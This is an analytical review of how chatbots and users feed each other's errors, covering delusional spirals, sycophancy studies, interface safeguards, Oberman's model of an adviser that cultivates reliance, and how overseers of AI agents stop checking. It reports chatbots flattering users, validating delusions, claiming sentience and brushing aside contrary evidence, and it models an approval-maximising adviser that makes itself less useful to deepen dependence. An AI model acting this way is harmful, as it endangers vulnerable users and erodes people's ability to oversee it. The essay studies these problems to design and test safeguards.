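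A larger collection of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helped to start. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports that the group gathered through an online form. Of these, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and others close to someone affected. Clinicians read each report and judged that 102 clearly described delusions. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

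The clinicians also found loss of insight, meaning that the person did not recognise that something was wrong, in 22.1% of first-hand reports and 60.0% of second-hand ones. The gap could arise because other people see a problem that the person inside it can't, or because the two sets of reports describe different people. Anyone who fills in a form about harm to their own mental health has already recognised some of it, and families may mostly report the worst cases. A fairer test would collect first-hand and second-hand accounts of the same episode, with dates, and compare when each person first noticed something wrong.

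The reports contain little about how people recover. Eight, all first-hand, mentioned recovery, and 30 mentioned continuing symptoms. Most mentioned neither, so the reports don't give a recovery rate.

### Nineteen people's transcripts

Chat logs don't rely on people's memories. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the same 19 people whose messages Mehta and colleagues modelled. They read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient.

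They then had a language model read every message, together with the three before it, and score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted. Most codes needed a score of seven to count as a match, and the most sensitive needed nine. To check the model, people made 560 of the same decisions without seeing its answers. The model agreed with the majority of the human judges 77.9% of the time. Most of its errors were false matches, with the judges rejecting 116 of the 299 matches it had made in this sample.

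By this method, chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, though the paper elsewhere puts the figure at more than 80%. The category includes not only flattery but also restating what the user has just said, which made up 36.3% of chatbot messages and can be harmless. Still, in 37.5% of messages the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. When one participant showed the chatbot articles and other people's accounts that contradicted the belief, it dismissed them.

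Moore and colleagues also tested which messages were associated with longer conversations. For each message, they predicted how many more would follow, adjusting for how far into the conversation it came. After a message in which either party expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it continued for over 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to prompt them. Either way, longer conversations leave more time for a feedback loop to run.

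The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so it cannot show whether 70% is unusual. It also cannot show how often chatbot use leads to delusions, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of them. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, as did all of the reports in the study by Morrin and colleagues, so the two samples may overlap. The group began with people who had already suffered. One founder told Michigan Public (2026) that he had messaged people who posted about such experiences on Reddit, and that the first ten or so replies reported six deaths or hospitalisations.

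The sample is even less informative about how likely people are to notice. Someone who grew suspicious on the second day and closed the app would have had little reason to donate a transcript, and someone who still believed the chatbot would have seen no harm to report. The 19 cases show that a spiral can last for months despite evidence against it, but not how many people leave one early.

### What keeps a spiral going

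Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which differ in what would have to change for a spiral to stop. Dohnány and colleagues compare the spiral to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. If the comparison holds, changing either the person or the chatbot should slow the spiral. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic condition a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy one, and a chatbot is not psychotic. The objection to the name is fair, but the loop does not require the chatbot to be ill or to believe anything.

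In the statistical model by Mehta and colleagues, the user's effect on the chatbot was stronger at first, but after about two turns the chatbot's effect on the user was larger. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's effect on itself, which raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold during about a quarter of its messages. If this effect is the main mechanism, a user who starts to doubt may not be able to stop the spiral by saying so.

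Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, offers a similar explanation in DT Next. She describes chatbots as "improv machines" that add to the scene so far, and suggesting sleep would not fit a scene about a great discovery. Because memory can carry the scene into a new chat, switching to a system with none of his ChatGPT history may have helped Brooks.

The reporters' test with Claude and Gemini fits these accounts, since both models continued a story they had not started. But the excerpts contained Brooks's messages as well as ChatGPT's, so either could have influenced the result. Researchers could separate the two influences by replaying saved transcripts to a model, once with the chatbot's earlier replies rewritten to be neutral and once with only the user's messages rewritten that way. This would put nobody at risk, but it would show only what sustains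 the chatbot's side of the spiral.

### How common severe cases are

The broadest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to Raicu, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

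That figure is not the number of people ChatGPT made ill, because some of those users would have had symptoms without it and some had none. OpenAI warns that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the system wrongly flagged five in every 10,000 healthy users, for example, five of the seven it flags per 10,000 would be false alarms. The system also misses people, and someone like Brooks, who wrote mostly about mathematics, might not have looked like an emergency.

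The similar-looking 0.076% in *Who's in Charge?* is not comparable, because it counts conversations, not people, and covers much more than psychosis.

Psychiatrists' records give a third kind of count. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, searched case notes from a large psychiatric service and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have been harmful. The count leaves out people who never saw a psychiatrist, so it doesn't measure the risk to the public. It also misses patients whose psychiatrists did not write down their chatbot use.

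### Whether the illness came first

Perhaps these people were already becoming ill, and the chatbot only supplied the subject of their delusions. Patients have long built new technologies, such as radio and television, into their delusions. The blogger John Gruber objected that the report on Torres showed ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but offered no evidence that ChatGPT had caused them (Gruber, 2025).

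A good deal of evidence supports the objection. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists several published cases in which the person had a prior condition such as bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or psychosis. Of the first-hand reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 54.7% mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8.4% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Brooks used cannabis and Torres used ketamine, and either drug could have contributed.

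But neither man had a known history of such illness. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that people with AI-related delusions tend to be older than the usual age of onset for psychotic illness. Hamilton Morrin said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that an earlier set of cases showed clear delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of schizophrenia. These observations suggest that many of these cases are not ordinary psychotic illness with a new theme, but don't identify the cause.

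Even the diagnosis can be uncertain. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, while his therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Brooks gave up his belief within an hour or so of getting a clear answer from outside, which suggests that it depended heavily on the conversation.

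A vulnerable person can also be in a loop. Mehta and colleagues point out that mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population and become a clinical problem when people are more preoccupied with them and more convinced of them. A chatbot could turn a passing idea into an illness even if it didn't start the idea. The objection is more damaging to the claim about noticing, because loss of insight is common in delusional episodes that have nothing to do with AI. When someone in a delusional episode rejects their family's warnings, the illness alone may explain it.

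An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, but a company could test whether a chatbot that is less likely to validate delusional beliefs reduces harm. It could give the new version to a random half of its users a few months before the rest. If the chatbot only supplies the subject matter of delusions, both halves should have equally many psychotic episodes, with different themes. If it helps to cause or prolong episodes, the half with the new version should have fewer or shorter ones. With ten million users in each half, OpenAI's rate would mean about 7,000 flagged users a week in each, so a 10% difference would be far larger than chance would normally produce. The researchers would need to count episodes from medical records, with users' consent, because people might reveal fewer symptoms to a chatbot that doesn't validate their beliefs.

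Dates offer weaker evidence. In the reports that gave one, harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI's sycophantic update and its cross-chat memory both arrived that April. But the dates may also reflect growth in the number of users and the fact that the group started collecting reports in August 2025, when those months were the most recent. A study could follow people from before they became heavy users and record their sleep, drug use and unusual beliefs. If sleeplessness and unusual beliefs usually came before heavy use, that would favour illness as the starting point. If they usually came after, the chatbot would be a more likely cause, though perhaps partly because it kept people awake.

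## Designs that help a user notice

Warnings did not protect people in the writing experiments, so a product that helps users notice a loop has to do more than tell them that AI can be biased. It could lower the loop's gain so that errors fade before anyone has to spot them, slow the loop so that users have time to check, or supply an outside reference that shows how far their judgement has moved.

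Researchers have tested most of these designs only on single decisions. A participant judges a case, gets advice and moves on to the next, and the participant's decisions don't affect later advice. Such experiments can show that a design helps people catch errors, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help over weeks of conversation in which each reply builds on the last.

### Lowering the gain

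A developer can lower the gain by training or instructing a model to disagree when the user's claim calls for it. Even a modest change could matter. In the earlier example, the chatbot enlarged the man's error by a factor of 1.3, and the error doubled in about 18 rounds. With a factor of 1.1, the gain would be

1 + 0.30 × (1.1 − 1) − 0.05 = 0.98

and the error would halve in about 34 rounds, although the chatbot would still be exaggerating his suspicion.

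OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. That figure does not measure the feedback loop's gain, which also depends on how much each reply moves the user. The main drawback of reducing sycophancy is lower popularity, since Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the default chatbot more than the one that put accuracy first.

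Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that on 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to give Free and Go users shorter replies with fewer compliments. Cutting flattery can also make sycophancy harder to spot, if a chatbot stops calling every question excellent but agrees with users as often as before.

Limiting memory could reduce how much the feedback loop amplifies a user's views from one conversation to the next. *Recalling Too Well* tested this with simulated users who expressed a mistaken view in one conversation, and measured how often a model then abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it was given the earlier chat, and 18.1% to 41.2% of the time when it used one of three commercial memory systems.

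In one of those systems, Mem0, the assistant's objections had little effect on sycophancy. When the user did not back down, the sycophancy rate was 43.7% if the assistant had supported the mistake and 42.1% if it had criticised it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake. A user can therefore correct the memory, but only after noticing the error. Storing the assistant's side of the conversation, or a summary of the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy without harming factual recall.

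Switching memory off would also discard useful corrections from users. When the simulated user had been right and the model initially wrong, the memory systems led the model to the right answer on 72–87% of moral questions. This experiment comes closer to a loop than most because it carries a belief from one conversation into another, but it covers only one pass and involves no real people.

Developers can also change the order in which people see information. In the experiment with Amazon products, Wang and colleagues estimated that an AI summary moved people's ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the customer reviews, and by about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Putting the summary last makes it less convenient, because many people read a summary to avoid reading the reviews.

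### Slowing the loop

Some interfaces make users think before they can accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. Some received AI suggestions with explanations, while others used forcing designs, one of which asked them to decide before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient.

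| Outcome | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist bad advice without reducing their overall accuracy, but on questions where the AI gave bad advice, they still did worse than people who had no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, reliance on wrong advice fell only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

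The benefit also varied between people. Among those who said they enjoyed thinking hard, the share who followed the wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant drop. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) says users gave the most effective forcing designs the lowest ratings. On average, however, people found forcing more complex but did not trust or like it significantly less.

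Newer results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to imagine changing a step, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

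Participants who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with those who imagined changes, not with those who did neither exercise. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions exercise than with no exercise. Participants thought imagining changes was more helpful than looking for assumptions, so how helpful people find a safeguard is a poor guide to whether it works.

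Other forms of forcing also have problems. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence improved people's performance, but reflective questions reduced their trust. *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions doctors who grow tired of alerts.

Asking users for a judgement before showing them AI advice is still useful because it records doubts that the advice might otherwise remove. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Higher stakes raised the rate among people with advice only to 7%.

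With a chatbot, however, asking first could backfire, because a sycophantic chatbot that learns the man's opinion may agree with it. The advice in the meal experiment did not depend on the participant's answer. A safer interface would record how sure he is that his colleague is excluding him, but would not pass his answer to the model.

Break reminders slow the loop without asking the user to make a judgement. In August 2025, OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, which shows the message "is this a good time for a break?" during long sessions (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). Brooks might have seen one during his 300 hours of conversation if the feature had existed, but the man who had short weekly chats would probably never trigger one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, suggests that frequency of use and changes in use may reveal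 dependence better than session length.

OpenAI says it judges success by return visits rather than session length (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). A user who takes a break and then resumes the same conversation counts as a success by that measure, even if the loop continues. There seems to be no published test of whether the break reminders affect what users believe.

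### Showing people how far they have moved

An interface could save a person's first judgement and display it beside the final one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared estimates that participants in a pathology experiment made first without AI and then with it. Their estimates moved moderately towards the AI's figure, and the advice appeared to influence them more under time pressure. The experiment measured this shift but did not test whether seeing it helps people correct for it. Wang and colleagues suggest showing shoppers which source influenced them most, but they have not tested that either.

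A prototype for writers shows some of the difficulties. Welzel and Vincent (*Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 2026) first had 47 people write about a short story, once with an AI suggestion and once without. Participants' vocabulary overlapped slightly more with the suggestion when they had seen it (0.108 versus 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference came mainly from the task in which the suggestion was a complete answer rather than an outline.

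Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as someone writes, how closely the draft matches the AI text they consulted. Four students tried it, too few to show that the display works. One tried to lower the bars, and another concluded that they could rely on the AI more.

Such a display also needs a baseline. On a measure of similarity in meaning, people who had never seen the suggestion scored 0.64 and those who had scored 0.68, so most of the similarity came from writing about the same story. A writer can also lower the bars by paraphrasing the AI's idea.

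Marking which ideas came from the model has a similar weakness. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people made the most errors about AI ideas they had put into their own words, and software that marks only pasted text would label those sentences as the user's own. To mark them correctly, the user or the software would have to record the source of each idea when it first came up.

Accurate marks could keep the man from mistaking the chatbot's suggestion about his manager for a conclusion he reached independently. They would not show whether the suggestion was right or how much it had influenced him.

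He could also open a fresh conversation with memory switched off, since Jain and colleagues found that earlier context often increases sycophancy. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a similar test, in which the writer expressed opposite views in separate chats. ChatGPT only partly agreed that social media had made people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" when told that it had made them lonelier. The difference might reflect flattery or a tendency to favour the second view, and one pair of questions is not enough to tell which.

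Switching to a different model removes the conversation history, but the new model may share the same tendencies, as the reporters' test with Brooks's conversation showed. Someone who knows the colleague would be a better reference, and the man should ask for their view before he describes his theory.

### A monthly check for a recruiter

A recruiter who uses an assistant to decide which applicants to interview could, once a month, take ten new files at random and judge them before the assistant has processed them. She would record "interview" or "reject" for each, with a one-sentence reason, and then judge the same files with the assistant's help. A colleague who does not use the assistant would also judge them, without seeing either set of verdicts.

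Suppose she changes three of the ten verdicts, each time towards the assistant's recommendation. The assistant may have influenced her, but people also change their minds when they read a file twice. If she changes 20% of her verdicts on a second reading without AI, she will change three or more out of ten by chance in about one month in three. She can find her own rate by rereading some files without the assistant, and should combine several months of results before drawing a conclusion.

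| Pattern over several months | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Her assisted verdicts differ from her unaided ones, and the colleague agrees with the unaided ones | The assistant is changing her decisions | The assistant corrects a mistake that she and the colleague share |
| Her unaided verdicts move towards the assistant's and away from the colleague's | She has adopted the assistant's standards | She has learned something that the colleague has not |
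| All the verdicts agree | The assistant has little influence on these files | The files were easy, or everyone has the same bias |

The second pattern is easy to miss without the colleague. As the recruiter's unaided verdicts become more like the assistant's, she changes fewer of them, so the assistant appears to influence her less. People's first answers shifted in this way in Glickman and Sharot's experiments. Her verdicts from the first month, or ideally from before she began using the assistant, therefore matter more than any later ones.

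None of these comparisons shows who is right. To find out, she would need results, such as scores from interviewers who do not know the recommendations. She would also have to interview a few applicants the assistant rejected, to learn whether it missed good candidates. Ten files a month are too few to reveal bias against a group that supplies only one or two of them.

The check takes perhaps two hours a month. She may also read the ten files more carefully than usual because she knows they are a test, so the result could understate how much she relies on the assistant on a busy afternoon.

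### Alternatives to the single answer

These designs mostly keep the chatbot format. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that this format narrows what people see. A search engine lists sources that may disagree, but a chatbot usually gives one reply that reads like an objective summary, and the user can't see which perspectives it left out. Chatbots often end by offering a choice of next steps, which gives users a sense of control but doesn't invite them to dispute the answer.

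Asking several chatbots may not restore the missing perspectives. The paper cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which models of different families and sizes, asked for a metaphor about time, all gave one of two answers.

The paper proposes four kinds of alternative. Some tools could replace conversation with sliders, simulations or structured queries, so that users can see how the output changes with the input. Others could be built from separate components that people can inspect and replace. The remaining chatbots could offer several perspectives on subjective questions. Governments could support these options through what they fund and buy.

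The recruiter could, for example, use a slider to give less weight to years of experience and watch the ranking change. That would show her that the order depends on a choice of weights, which she couldn't see from a single ranked list. The man would benefit less than the recruiter if a chatbot offered him several explanations but drew them all from his own account of the colleague.

The paper makes an argument but does not test these formats. It also accepts that conversation suits some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. The Amazon experiment supports part of the paper's argument, because the AI summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. But *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that more information does not always help people tell good advice from bad.

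### What the companies changed

OpenAI has published the most figures, and nearly all of them are about replies. After it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). That guards against replies that please the user only briefly, but not against a loop that changes what satisfies the user.

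GPT-5 became the default model that August, and OpenAI reports that it gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an October update raised the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis, and from 77% to 91% for those related to suicide. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations to safer models and letting parents switch off memory for teenagers.

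Long conversations were a known weakness. Digital Trends reports that by October 2026, newer models followed the rules in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. It also cites outside research by the nonprofit lab Transluce, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

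"Safety summaries" are the change aimed most directly at slow developments, because they help ChatGPT detect risk that only becomes clear over time. They cover self-harm and harm to others, so they would not detect the man's growing suspicion.

Anthropic and Google have released products that do more than return a single answer. Users of Anthropic's Claude Design edit directly on a canvas, and Google's NotebookLM answers from documents the user uploads and cites them in the text. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues give both as examples of this approach, but offer no evidence that users notice more with them. Anthropic's main measurement is *Who's in Charge?*, which rated conversations instead of comparing users' judgement before and after them. Better replies may well weaken the feedback loop, but none of this work shows whether users became better at noticing their own drift.

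### Users who dislike friction

A safeguard cannot help people who stop using the product. When ChatGPT told users to "take a breath" or "stop spiraling", some felt infantilised and cancelled their subscriptions, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* (2026). OpenAI toned down these phrases in March 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut 'cringe' replies and improve answer quality* reports that the same update also cut disclaimers and caveats.

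Those users were objecting to a chatbot that guessed their state of mind, often wrongly. They might react differently to a record of their own earlier judgement, which they can check. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between everyday replies with and without safety summaries, so some safeguards cause no friction. But a safeguard that users don't see can only weaken the feedback loop. To help them notice a change in their own judgement, a product has to interrupt them at some point.

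The design can do this occasionally, as the recruiter's check does, rather than before every decision. An employer can also require such a check, but a company that competes for users may lose them to a rival without one. Any trial should count the people who leave, because if those in the strongest loops leave first, results from the remaining users will overstate how well the design works.

### Who decides what counts as undue influence

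The other objection is that a company shouldn't decide which influences on an adult are undue. It applies most strongly to models that disagree "when warranted", because someone has to decide when disagreement is warranted. That is easy for arithmetic, but when the question is whether a colleague is hostile or a marriage is worth saving, a company could replace the user's bias with its own. OpenAI says ChatGPT should guide people with personal challenges rather than decide for them, but this leaves open how firmly it should guide them.

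A display of measured influence avoids much of this problem. It can show the recruiter that she changed three verdicts without suggesting that she should have kept them. She may reasonably decide to rely on the assistant more, as one of Welzel and Vincent's students did. Designers who omit the display are also making a decision about users, who are left with an often mistaken impression of their own independence.

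Users could choose how large a shift should prompt a check. They would do best to choose early, since once in a loop they may come to believe that no check is needed. But a limit they can never change would bind them to an opinion they may have had good reason to give up. The man could instead ask a friend to talk it over with him before he raises the limit or switches off the check.

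## Oversight from outside the conversation

If a user switches off a check or never had one, someone outside the conversation could still look for a loop. Companies, employers and regulators mostly rely on approval ratings, complaints and pre-launch tests, and all three can miss a loop. The ratings come from the same people whose judgement may have shifted. People complain when something visibly goes wrong, which may never happen to the man who suspects his colleague. Pre-launch tests take place before anyone has used the system for months.

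*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out which safeguards can fail in this way. The model describes an AI adviser that can only talk. Some researchers have proposed keeping AI systems safe by restricting them to answering questions, since people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman replies that people can ignore any one message, but the share of advice they follow can grow over a long relationship. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The assistant is usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they still want to go to the same places but can't reconstruct the route alone.

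### How reliance grows

Reliance in the model is the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. It changes after each message:

new reliance = (1 − decay) × old reliance + growth × (1 − old reliance)

Growth measures how strongly a message builds reliance. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging one. It applies only to decisions that don't yet follow the advice, so each gain in reliance is smaller than the last. Decay measures how quickly people go back to their own judgement when nothing is building their reliance.

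In each round, the adviser can either answer as helpfully as possible, which adds nothing to reliance, or cultivate reliance with a message that is slightly less useful. Its reward is the user's approval:

approval = quality of the message + gain × reliance

The last term represents the effect of existing reliance: users who already defer to the adviser second-guess it less, so they rate the same answer higher. Oberman assumes this effect but does not measure it. If it exists, an adviser that encourages reliance gives up some approval now and receives a little more in every later round.

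### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In Oberman's example, the gain is 1, a cultivating message costs 0.1 in approval, growth is 0.01 and there is no decay. Each round's approval counts for 95% as much as the previous round's. A cultivating message in the first round raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in each of the n rounds that follow. The discounted total is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

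In a 15-round session, 14 rounds follow the first, and the total is 0.097, just under the loss of 0.1. In a 16-round session, the total is 0.102. An adviser that maximises approval therefore cultivates reliance in 16-round sessions but not in 15-round ones.

The switch is abrupt, but its first effects are tiny. The figures in this table are derived here from the model's formulas, and Oberman does not report them.

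| Length of relationship | Cultivating messages | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

The adviser stops cultivating reliance at 47% because too few decisions are left that don't already rely on it. If it cultivated reliance in every round, whether or not it benefited from doing so, reliance would rise from 0 to 14% in 15 rounds and to 63% in 100 (also derived here).

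A company that tracked approval ratings would get little warning. In the endless relationship, approval drops by 0.1 with the first cultivating message, passes its starting level after 11 such messages, and ends 0.47 above that level. Users would have little to complain about, since each message is nearly as helpful as the best one available.

Comparing the advice with what the person was going to do anyway would not help either. In the model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends exactly what the person already planned. If the man already plans to keep a list of the meetings he missed and a chatbot warmly endorses the idea, he does nothing differently that day, but he may be more willing to follow its next suggestion.

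These results depend heavily on decay. In an endless relationship, cultivation pays only if the discount factor, here 0.95, is greater than

cost ÷ (gain × growth + cost × (1 − decay))

This threshold is about 0.91 if reliance doesn't fade. If reliance faded by 5% per round, the threshold would be just over 0.95, and the adviser in the example would never cultivate. Oberman doesn't estimate how fast real users' reliance fades, so the example can't show whether any actual chatbot is above the threshold.

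### Launch checks, caps and resets

Oberman measures the harm by the worst case, which is what people can still guarantee for themselves, by their original standards, whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone always chooses a hard, worthwhile task over an easy one, and an adviser comes to influence 40% of their choices. They can now guarantee themselves the hard task only 60% of the time. They have lost security even if the adviser has always recommended the hard task so far.

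The model compares three safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Check at launch | Confirms that reliance is low at the start | Reliance rising afterwards |
| Permanent cap on reliance | Limits how much control the person can lose through reliance | Cultivation up to the cap |
| Reset to zero after short sessions | Removes the incentive to cultivate | Strong influence within a session |

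The launch check certifies the starting level of reliance and requires that no message shift behaviour by more than current reliance allows. It fails because a message can only affect the decisions that follow advice, so every message meets that requirement, however high reliance has climbed. Oberman proves that no such check can put a useful limit on the eventual loss if it ignores how long the relationship will last, though the loss need not be large in every case.

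A cap works better because the conversation can't change it. An employer could impose a rough version by requiring staff to decide a fixed share of cases without the assistant. However, the general guarantee is weak. It limits the loss to

cap ÷ (1 − discount)²

With a discount of 0.95, a cap of 5% allows a loss of 20, the most anyone in the model could lose, so the guarantee is useful only for caps below 5%. In simple cases, a cap limits losses more tightly than the guarantee does. In the two-task example, a 5% cap would limit the loss to 5% in each round.

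The reset is harder to carry out in practice than in the model, where it returns the person's reliance to a fixed level. The result about incentives assumes that this level is zero, but a company can delete a chatbot's memory and the user will still have the habit of following its advice. Oberman acknowledges that influence within a session can be large if the user still trusts the chatbot after the reset. Developers might remove the incentive more directly by training a model only on approval from short sessions, so that it is not rewarded for anything it gains later.

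Caps and resets don't undo what has already happened. Suppose the chatbot urges the man to resign from a job he can't get back. Even if a cap keeps his reliance at 5% and he would never resign on his own, the chance that he has resigned passes one half after 14 messages. Caps and resets also don't restore lost skills, such as a driver's ability to find the way alone, and Oberman leaves this kind of loss out of the calculation.

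The model also simplifies people. It gives each person a single level of reliance, although someone may follow a chatbot's recipes but ignore its marriage advice. It holds their wishes fixed, so it can't describe a loop that changes what they want. And it assumes that people either do what a message says or do what they would have done anyway. It therefore can't represent Oberman's example of a driver who sees an odd route, guesses that there is traffic ahead and picks a third road.

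The man's loop works mostly through that missing response. He takes in the chatbot's reading of his colleague, combines it with what he sees at work and makes his own plan. For his case, the model supports the general point that testing messages one at a time can miss a harm that builds up across them, but it does not predict how far his opinion will move.

### Following people over time

A slow drift is much easier to measure after it has built up. In the first section's example, the man's error started at 10 points. After one round it was 10.4 with the chatbot, and would have been 9.5 with outside evidence alone. After 18 rounds, the figures would be about 20 and 4. Suppose a study compares people like him with and without the chatbot, and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 7,750 people in each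 group after one round, but only 24 after 18 rounds.

A study of these feedback loops needs a baseline from before people start using the system. Without one, it could miss a loop. A sycophantic chatbot might make suspicious people more suspicious and trusting people more trusting, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers need to know which way each person leaned at the start to tell whether they moved further in that direction.

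A study also needs a comparison group, because opinions shift for other reasons and people with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones later. An employer could give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of its recruiters now and to the rest in six months. Hardly anyone can do this with a public chatbot that people already use, but the company behind it could randomly vary one feature, such as memory. The comparison would then measure the effect of memory, not of the whole chatbot.

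The measurements have to be made without the AI system. The man could answer a short questionnaire from someone else, so that the chatbot never sees his answers. The recruiter could be measured on the files she judges alone in her monthly check, and people in the comparison group can judge the same files.

Some people may refuse to be tested without AI, as some of METR's programmers did, so researchers should report who dropped out and how much they had been using the system.

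All of this requires sensitive records. To learn whether a chatbot has changed the man's view of his colleague, someone has to store what he thinks of that colleague. An outside research group could hold the questionnaires separately from the chat logs, publish only group results and delete individual answers on a fixed date. Participants should be able to see their own results, but their employers should not. Seeing the results may be the only way participants learn how much their views have changed.

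### Overseers who use AI themselves

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what an AI system does. This works less well if the person's judgement depends on the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper is about agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps by themselves and ask the user for permission along the way. People who approve one request after another stop reading the requests closely and get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If developers then train the agent using these approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve.

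Two small studies of programmers describe what this oversight looks like. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. They put real effort into oversight before the agent started, by setting limits, agreeing a plan and splitting the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work. Afterwards, they used four shortcuts:

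- They took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the overseer is least likely to spot an error unaided. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but also that they were no judge of Go. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results agreed. Agreement is a useful check only if the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

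The developers still reviewed some work carefully. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, and another checked agents' work more strictly than a colleague's work. They were less strict mainly with prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks were small, so oversight of longer tasks may look different.

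In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), Catalan, Monderin and colleagues watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers concentrated while agreeing on the plan. Once the agent began producing code, two of them looked around the room, and one made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

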